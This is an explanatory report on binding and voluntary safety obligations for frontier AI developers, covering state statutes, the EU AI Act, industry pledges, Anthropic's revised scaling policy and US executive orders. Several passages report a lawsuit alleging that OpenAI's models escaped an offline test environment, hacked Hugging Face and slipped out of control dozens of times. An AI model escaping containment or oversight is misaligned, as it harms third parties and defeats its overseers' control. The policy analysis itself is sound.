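# Binding and Voluntary Safety Obligations for Frontier AI Developers, and the Reliance on Company Self-Reporting

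## What makes a frontier AI safety obligation binding or voluntary?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes on frontier models, and the European Union regulates them through its AI Act. Developers' other safety obligations are voluntary and come from a European code of practice, an accord that the White House organised, and the developers' own safety policies and public assurances.

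The words "binding" and "voluntary" describe this mixture only roughly. A company can have a legal duty to follow a policy it wrote itself, and it can be sued over a promise that no law required it to make.

### Frontier models, frameworks and transparency reports

Developers train an AI model by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting its numerical parameters, called weights. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually written in FLOP (floating-point operations). Lawmakers use it as a proxy for capability. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations. A machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning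 or reinforcement learning, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation. A foundation model is one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. Illinois uses the same definition. The EU has a lower threshold of 10^25, which the European Commission is reviewing.

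A developer knows how much compute it used to train a model before any outsider does, so determining whether a law applies depends first on the company's own information. California's legislators seem to have recognized this problem, since SB 53 instructs the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify which developers they cover.

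A safety framework is a company's written policy on severe risks from its models: how it assesses them, and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. SB 53 calls this document a "frontier AI framework" and lists ten topics that a large frontier developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, affiliates included) has to address. The core is a set of capability thresholds, a way of assessing whether a model has reached them, and the mitigations that follow if it has. The developer must also describe

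- how it reviews those mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- how it uses outside evaluators;
- how it protects unreleased weights from theft;
- how it identifies and responds to safety incidents;
- how it manages risks from its own internal use of a model, including a model that gets around oversight.

The rest covers standards, updates and internal governance. All of this concerns what the statute calls catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

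SB 53 lets the developer set the thresholds and decide which mitigations are enough. California Assembly staff, analysing an earlier version of the bill, noted that it did "not prescribe any particular standards for these plans".

A transparency report covers a single frontier model, unlike the framework, which covers all of a company's frontier models. Developers usually publish the report as a "system card" or "model card", and SB 53 allows either. Every frontier developer must state the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. Large frontier developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps the developers took under the framework for that model.

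### Five questions to ask of any obligation

1. Who imposed it? It may have been a legislature, a government that asked for a signature, or the company itself.
2. What does it require? Some rules spell out the content. Others leave the company to write it.
3. What triggers it? Common triggers are a compute threshold, the release of a model and the discovery of an incident. For some obligations a public statement is enough.
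4. Who can enforce it? Only the state's Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalty, so a member of the public who suspects a breach can complain but cannot collect.
5. What does a breach cost? Under SB 53 the ceiling is $1 million per violation.

A legal duty does not always carry a specific penalty. SB 53 requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish transparency reports and to notify the state of critical safety incidents, which include events such as a loss of control that injures someone. But the act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that trained a model above the compute threshold would owe both duties and face no civil penalty under the act for ignoring them. California's general law against unlawful business practices might still apply. By most people's standards, the smaller company's obligations are binding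 but rather weak.

### From statute to bare promise

The strictest obligations are statutory duties whose content the legislature fixed, such as California's incident-reporting rule. A frontier developer that discovers a critical safety incident has 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to do so. The company can't choose the deadline or the recipient, but it still has some discretion because it must judge whether an event meets the definition, and a phrase like "materially increased catastrophic risk" leaves room for argument.

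SB 53's framework duty carries the same penalty but works differently. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the Attorney General can sue if the company fails to follow it. The state therefore enforces commitments that the company wrote itself. The legislature found that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Making this practice a duty was a real change, because a company can now be penalized for ignoring its framework. However, the company still writes the framework and can revise it. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the act doesn't require an official to approve the change. A developer can therefore lawfully drop an inconvenient commitment if it publicly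 explains why. It also has an incentive to write vague commitments, since they are harder to breach.

The EU's arrangement is harder to classify because it combines binding duties with a voluntary code. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (the Act's category for the most capable models) to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and under *Article 56* of the Act the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, can only invite them to sign. In the text of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until an official European technical standard replaces it. Under *Article 55*, a provider that follows neither a code nor a standard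 must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. A provider that refuses to sign therefore breaks no rule, but it must still meet every underlying duty and prove that it does so by other means.

One of the Act's recitals describes a power for the Commission to approve a code and give it general validity across the Union, which could have brought the Code closer to law. Article 56 no longer contains that power since legislators amended it in 2026, but it does let the Commission write its own common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

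A public promise with no safety statute behind it can still have legal consequences if it misleads people. On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, and no court has yet ruled on the case. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of an offline test environment in July and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The suit relies partly on the state's Unfair Competition Law, under which it seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation,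 according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

To win on deception, the state has to show that the company's statements misled people. Dangerous testing alone would not prove that, although the suit also makes a public nuisance claim about the conduct itself, which doesn't depend on any promise. A developer that promises little, or openly withdraws a promise, is therefore much less exposed to a deception claim than one that says a lot. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer also risks the $1 million penalty if it makes a materially false or misleading claim about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its own framework, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith.

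The last category is promises with no enforcement. In September 2026 several major AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement to develop AI responsibly that NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes as nonbinding. No authority can sanction a signatory for ignoring it, so a breach by itself brings only embarrassment. But if a company advertised its adherence to the accord while disregarding it, a state attorney general might treat the advertisement as deceptive.

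### Who supplies the evidence

An enforcer can act only on breaches it learns about, and its chance of learning about them has little to do with how binding the rule is. Most of the binding rules for frontier AI rely on self-reporting, meaning that the regulator or the public gets the relevant facts from the regulated company. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), observes that the California, New York and EU regimes generally require developers to assess their own risks and disclose what they find, and that Illinois adds independent verification.

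Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 more generously in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice. In their view, the law relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and also empowers government bodies to verify the claims. An earlier version of the bill would have strengthened verification by requiring independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement in response to opposition (California Assembly, 2025). The act still lets the public, as well as companies, report incidents, and it protects employees who take concerns to the Attorney General.

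The state's lawsuit against OpenAI illustrates how much can depend on a company's own account. According to the complaint, OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure came from OpenAI itself, and NPR reports that it exceeds both what the company had disclosed publicly and what outside researchers had found. This counts in favour of self-reporting, because nobody else had the figure, but against leaving disclosure to the company's discretion, because the public learned the figure from the state's complaint.

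Voluntary arrangements also differ in whether the company reports on itself or an outside body examines it. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published a framework for disclosing rogue behaviour by its models, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*; the company decides what goes into each disclosure. The federal government has a voluntary framework for evaluating cybersecurity, which Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, includes in his overview of US frontier AI rules. Under that framework, an outside body examines a model but does not check whether the company has kept its commitments.

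| | The company reports on itself | An outside body checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | California's duty to report critical safety incidents | Illinois's annual independent audit, from 2028 |
| **Voluntary** | OpenAI's framework for disclosing rogue model behaviour | US government cybersecurity evaluations |

The Illinois audit is the only example here that combines legal force with an outside check on compliance. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied". The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, but it may not tie the payment to the audit's result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

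### The instruments and their dates

In early December 2026, California's was the only one of the three state laws in force. New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amended version takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois act takes effect on the same day. The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024, but its duties for the most capable models began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

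| Instrument | Jurisdiction | In force | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | European Union | 1 August 2024; duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025 | Yes |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | European Union | Published July 2025 | No |
| Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | California | 1 January 2026 | Yes |
| Digital Omnibus on AI (amends the AI Act) | European Union | July 2026 | Yes |
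| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | United States (federal) | Signed September 2026 | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended | New York | 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | Illinois | 1 January 2027; some duties from 1 January 2028 | Yes |

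## What have companies promised voluntarily, and have they kept their promises?

By the time California passed its frontier AI law in September 2025, the big developers had been making safety promises for two years, first to the White House and then at an international summit in Seoul. They have kept many of the easier ones, as far as outsiders can tell. The hardest was a pledge to stop work on a model they couldn't make safe, and the leading companies have since weakened or dropped it.

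### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to accept eight commitments. Eight more companies signed in September, among them Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the signatories promised to

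1. test models by red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), using both their own staff and outsiders;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with governments and each other;
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help users recognise AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish a report on the abilities, limitations and safety tests of each significant new model;
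7. prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies took on these commitments "immediately", but the text sets no deadlines for showing results and has several loopholes. Commitments about particular models apply only to models more powerful than any released by July 2023. On a literal reading, a company whose next model only matched GPT-4 did not have to red-team it or publish a report on it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that the September version changed the comparison to the company's own best model, which closed most of that gap. Some of the wording is also very loose. For example, companies "commit generally" to protecting children, and they can leave dangerous-capability tests out of their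 reports if publishing them would be irresponsible.

The 2023 commitments expire when "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The text doesn't specify whose regulations count or who decides. California and the EU now regulate some of the same issues, so a company could argue that part of its promise has already lapsed. The Biden administration meant the promises to be temporary, calling them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The next administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but not the commitments.

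### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies made a second set of promises on 21 May 2024, at a summit that the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted in Seoul. The list in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu.ai. Each of the sixteen agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

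The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is more specific than the White House document. A signatory must set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it will keep risks below them, and decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches one. "In the extreme", signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep the risks below the thresholds, whereas the White House commitments contained no promise to stop development or deployment.

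The company sets its own thresholds, however, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It can withhold information whose disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Because the science is still developing, signatories' approaches to all eight paragraphs of the text "may evolve", provided that they publish their reasons. The pledge to stop is in the fourth paragraph, so a signatory can apparently revise even that. The text contains no exception for competition, so unless a company revised its approach, it had promised to stop regardless of what its rivals did.

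Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner who welcomed the agreement, said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it.

Many signatories met the deadline or came close. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, checked nine newly published policies for capability thresholds, protection of model weights, deployment safeguards, and conditions for halting deployment. METR's *Common Elements* (2025) also mentions similar documents from IBM and Samsung.

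At least one signatory appears to have broken the promise outright. Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu.ai, still had no published framework more than a year after the deadline, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute also urged Mistral to publish a "full safety framework". Promises to publish are among the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a framework is on a company's website.

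### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The policy matched rising levels of capability with required safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis from GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

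A year later Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported four shortfalls:

- It had finished a round of tests three days late.
- It had replaced some of the tests named in the policy.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do.
- In one domain, the company hadn't designed its tests to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged the risk from all of these lapses to be minimal. They were small, and the company disclosed them voluntarily. But in three of the four cases, its remedy included rewriting the rule. For instance, it extended the testing interval from three months to six, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. That may well be true, but a company can't extend a legal deadline it has missed.

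In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to its security standard and described the change as minor. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or state-compromised insiders. The previous version had explicitly excluded only insiders who were both sophisticated and state-compromised.

Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) for version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments", and to grade its progress against them. It also promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

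Anthropic justified the change by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the new version in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He wrote that people had too easily got the impression that the company was making commitments it could not back out of. This is a fair defence against the charge of bad faith, but it also means that the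 original pledge was weaker than much of its audience believed.

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out when Anthropic will still hold back. It covers "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
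| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed the competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a close competitor with poor safeguards. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case, although a race would put the most pressure on it then. The duty to delay was the core of its old pledge. The clauses still don't let Anthropic remove existing protections because a rival has weaker ones, and it undertakes to keep its current defences against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as they are now.

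The company did add requirements for such a decision. If it judges that the industry is imposing a high level of risk, but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must publish a comparison with its competitors. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

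Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute accused the leading companies of moving the goalposts, and the institute recommended that Anthropic reverse its "walk-back". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the reviewers, said that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. Anthropic would not describe its policy that way, but the policy does allow it to proceed while the overall risk is high.

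Much of this disagreement is about what would happen if one company paused. Anthropic expects that less careful developers would take the lead. But if every company will stop only when the others do, quite possibly none will, and neither side can cite a case of a leading developer pausing alone. If Anthropic is right, its argument is a reason not to rely on voluntary pledges at all, because competition would lead companies to break any pledge that put them at a disadvantage. Anthropic seems to accept much of this, writing that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, perhaps through national regulation.

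Anthropic probably kept to the letter of its Seoul promise while giving up the part that most people cared about. It had pledged, without any condition about rivals, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds. But the Seoul text lets a company change its approach if it gives public reasons, and Anthropic gave them at length.

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and not every change loosened it. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause but did not commit it to pausing. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Where legal requirements such as California's differ from the RSP, Anthropic handles them in separate compliance documents. California therefore cannot necessarily enforce a promise made in the RSP, even though state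 law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

### The other companies' frameworks

The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some companies cited conditions about competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the labs' voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement.

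The institute's summer 2026 index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, one of which is the quality of their safety frameworks. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades, using their own weightings, and the institute averaged the results. The evidence was public material up to 3 June 2026, plus answers to the institute's survey of the companies. The table gives the framework grades for the five largest Western developers in the index, with the main changes the institute wants.

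| Company | Framework grade | Changes that the Future of Life Institute recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | Restore the pause commitment; use quantitative thresholds |
| OpenAI | C+ | Stop leadership from overriding the company's Safety Advisory Group; make thresholds measurable |
| Google DeepMind | C | Establish who can halt a deployment; restore the pause commitment; add an independent audit |
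| Meta | C- | Make thresholds measurable; set up audits of the framework |
| xAI | D | Connect thresholds to decisions about deployment |

The institute's most basic complaint is about xAI, where it found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. OpenAI has an internal safety advisory group, but the company's leaders can overrule it. The institute couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement.

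The frameworks have become more thorough in other ways. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) and the risks of using models inside the company. Meta's gives more detail on how it identifies risks. All five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, while the four leading companies promised less about stopping.

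Overall, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek failed. OpenAI's grade had fallen from C+ since the previous winter, while Meta's had improved from D.

These grades are informed opinion and don't measure compliance with particular promises. Z.ai received a D- for its framework despite not having published one, which the institute says largely reflects Chinese regulation. The reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. The institute wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies, and its panel includes prominent critics of the industry. These limitations don't make the specific criticisms wrong, but the difference between a C and a C+ shouldn't matter much.

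### Scoring the White House promises

Wang and colleagues did something closer to an audit. They broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted word for word from the text. They then searched the documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had done what each indicator describes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on about 76%. The whole team discussed the rest.

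The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work.

| Company | Overall | Red-teaming | Protecting model weights | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 100% | 67% | 71% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
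| Google | 77% | 67% | 33% | 86% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 33% | 67% | 71% |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% | 33% | 86% |
| Meta | 67% | 67% | 0% | 71% |

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. By the researchers' count, 11 of the 16 scored zero. The average was 17% if Palantir scored zero and 23% if it got full marks, and the published text and tables disagree on which is right. The next weakest areas were rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws (34%), red-teaming (35%) and helping with society's greatest challenges (35%). Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. They had signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

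The highest average score, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images. That average is inflated because half the companies made no models that produce audio or images but received full marks anyway. The other eight averaged 84%, which was still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Vague promises were hard to score. The researchers gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They were stricter where the wording allowed it. Salesforce claimed credit for its bug bounty programme but received none because it hadn't specified that the programme covered its AI systems.

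Even a high score doesn't show that a promise changed anything, because a company that would have red-teamed its models anyway gets the same score as one that started because it had promised to. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

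A more serious limitation is that both this study and the Future of Life Institute's index mostly score what companies disclose. A company would fail on weight security if it kept excellent protections secret, and would pass if it falsely claimed to have them and nobody caught the lie. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem of secrecy, noting that the companies promised public reports only under the sixth commitment and that there are good security reasons not to describe defences in detail. The low scores for weight security may therefore reflect secrecy as much as neglect, and the high scores elsewhere depend on the accuracy of the companies' own accounts.

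OpenAI's case shows how much a company's disclosures can differ from its conduct. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment in the institute's summer index because it tested broadly and worked with outside evaluators. Its models hacked Hugging Face a few weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence. The company may well have deserved credit for running many tests, but the published record gave little indication of how well it contained the models during them.

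### What happened in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry tried a similar approach decades earlier. In 1989, its trade association started Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety codes for member companies. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes it as a response to the industry's poor public image, which the 1984 Bhopal disaster had badly damaged.

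*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of the programme's members with those of other chemical companies, and found that the members were improving more slowly. Supporters of self-regulation had expected membership to make environmental improvement routine, while critics had expected companies to benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

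Even so, Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, Duke University's student newspaper, that chemical companies as a whole had been cleaning up, mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency. In the newspaper's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had since replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King later argued that his research with Lenox had helped to improve Responsible Care. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

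An accident at one chemical company damages the reputation of all of them, so each has a reason to let the others pay for safety. AI developers face much the same free-riding problem. Anthropic justified dropping its pledge with a related worry, that a developer holding back alone would fall behind its rivals.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Only a few companies build frontier models, and journalists and researchers watch them closely, so public embarrassment may work better on them than it did on an obscure chemical manufacturer. They also face new laws, the kind of outside pressure King considers necessary.

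The biggest difference is in the evidence. King and Lenox could check what membership achieved because federal law already made plants report their toxic releases to a public register, whether or not they had joined Responsible Care. This let them compare members with non-members. Researchers who study AI commitments lack a comparison group because nearly every leading Western developer has signed something, and they lack an outcome to measure because no public register yet records how often each company's safeguards fail.

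## What does the US federal government require, and what does it only ask?

In early December 2026, no federal statute imposed safety duties specifically on frontier developers. Members of Congress have proposed mandatory audits, incident reports and pre-release tests, but Tam notes that none of these proposals has become law. General federal law does apply to the companies. Hacking is a crime for anyone, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, can pursue a developer that deceives the public. Beyond what general law requires, the federal government can only make requests of frontier developers.

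### The reporting duty of 2023

The federal government briefly had a binding reporting rule. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. A company had to describe its training plans, say who held the model's weights and how it protected them, and share the results of its red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

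An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and can't create duties for private companies unless a statute already gives the president that power. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. This gave the reporting duty legal force without a vote in Congress.

The order required companies to share their test results, but it set no pass mark, and nobody needed permission to release a model. The companies wrote the reports themselves and sent them to the Commerce Department, not to the public. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since put the same 10^26 threshold into statutes, which are much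 harder to undo than an executive order.

### Testing by invitation

The Commerce Department also tests models under agreements that no statute requires developers to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give its AI Safety Institute early access to their models, and the Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By June 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to submit new models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

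In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, and the administration began to consider stricter rules. An early draft of an executive order would have made pre-release vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft gave the government 90 days with each model. Trump abandoned that version too, and on 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which is voluntary and cuts the period to 30 days.

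The order's text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and set a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
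3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

The order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. It also gives no criteria for choosing the trusted partners, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes.

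Unlike the state laws, which define a frontier model by a public compute threshold, the federal order uses a threshold that can be secret, so outsiders can't tell which models qualify even if they know everything about them. The threshold also concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would apparently fall outside it.

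On 4 August the White House presented the resulting framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and they agreed to it. The administration doesn't plan to publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous sources, some of whom spoke to Nolan for *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, but one person familiar with the briefing said it doesn't clearly define either term. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. During the review, the model sits in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the company's own employees may have limited use of it. Limiting employees' use could matter a good deal, because most proposals for governing AI have overlooked the risks of a company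 using an unreleased model internally.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework. Nolan points out that these include the Chinese models that most worry US officials. Smaller American labs worry that customers will prefer closed models that the government has reviewed.

Critics with different politics disliked the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, said that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only the companies can read it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Classifying the tests is defensible, since publishing them might show attackers what the models can do. Secrecy about the companies' own commitments is much harder to justify, and as long as it continues, no outsider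 can tell whether a company has kept them.

Thierer's phrase raises the question of how free a company is to refuse. Shortly before Anthropic released Mythos Preview, the Department of Defense labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners to punish companies it is in conflict with. A developer that depends on federal goodwill may feel obliged to take part, but such pressure is a poor substitute for a legal duty because the government can apply it for reasons unrelated to safety and withdraw it just as arbitrarily.

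On the day of the June order, OpenAI itself called for a binding national framework that would go further, with mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models, independent audits and whistleblower protection. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons, because large companies can afford such reviews more easily than small ones.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only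 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The one-page accord describes four layers of control and audit. It originally had no deadlines, but officials met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on some. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists these deadlines, citing a White House statement.

| Layer | What each company should do | Dates agreed in December | What the accord leaves open |
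|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and in use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure they don't hack systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | What makes a control "robust" |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a release |
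| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, how they test, and whether anyone publishes the results |
| Board committee | Receive the reports and make sure the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | What the committee must do about a serious problem |

Trump called the agreement "morally binding". It contains no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, according to the National Law Review. The government does not pick or approve the auditors.

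The accord's wording is also weak. The companies "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* argues that any government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody can show that a company has broken a belief. The writer had negotiated security agreements with companies at CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign investment. According to the article, the accord uses "will" only in a promise to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices".

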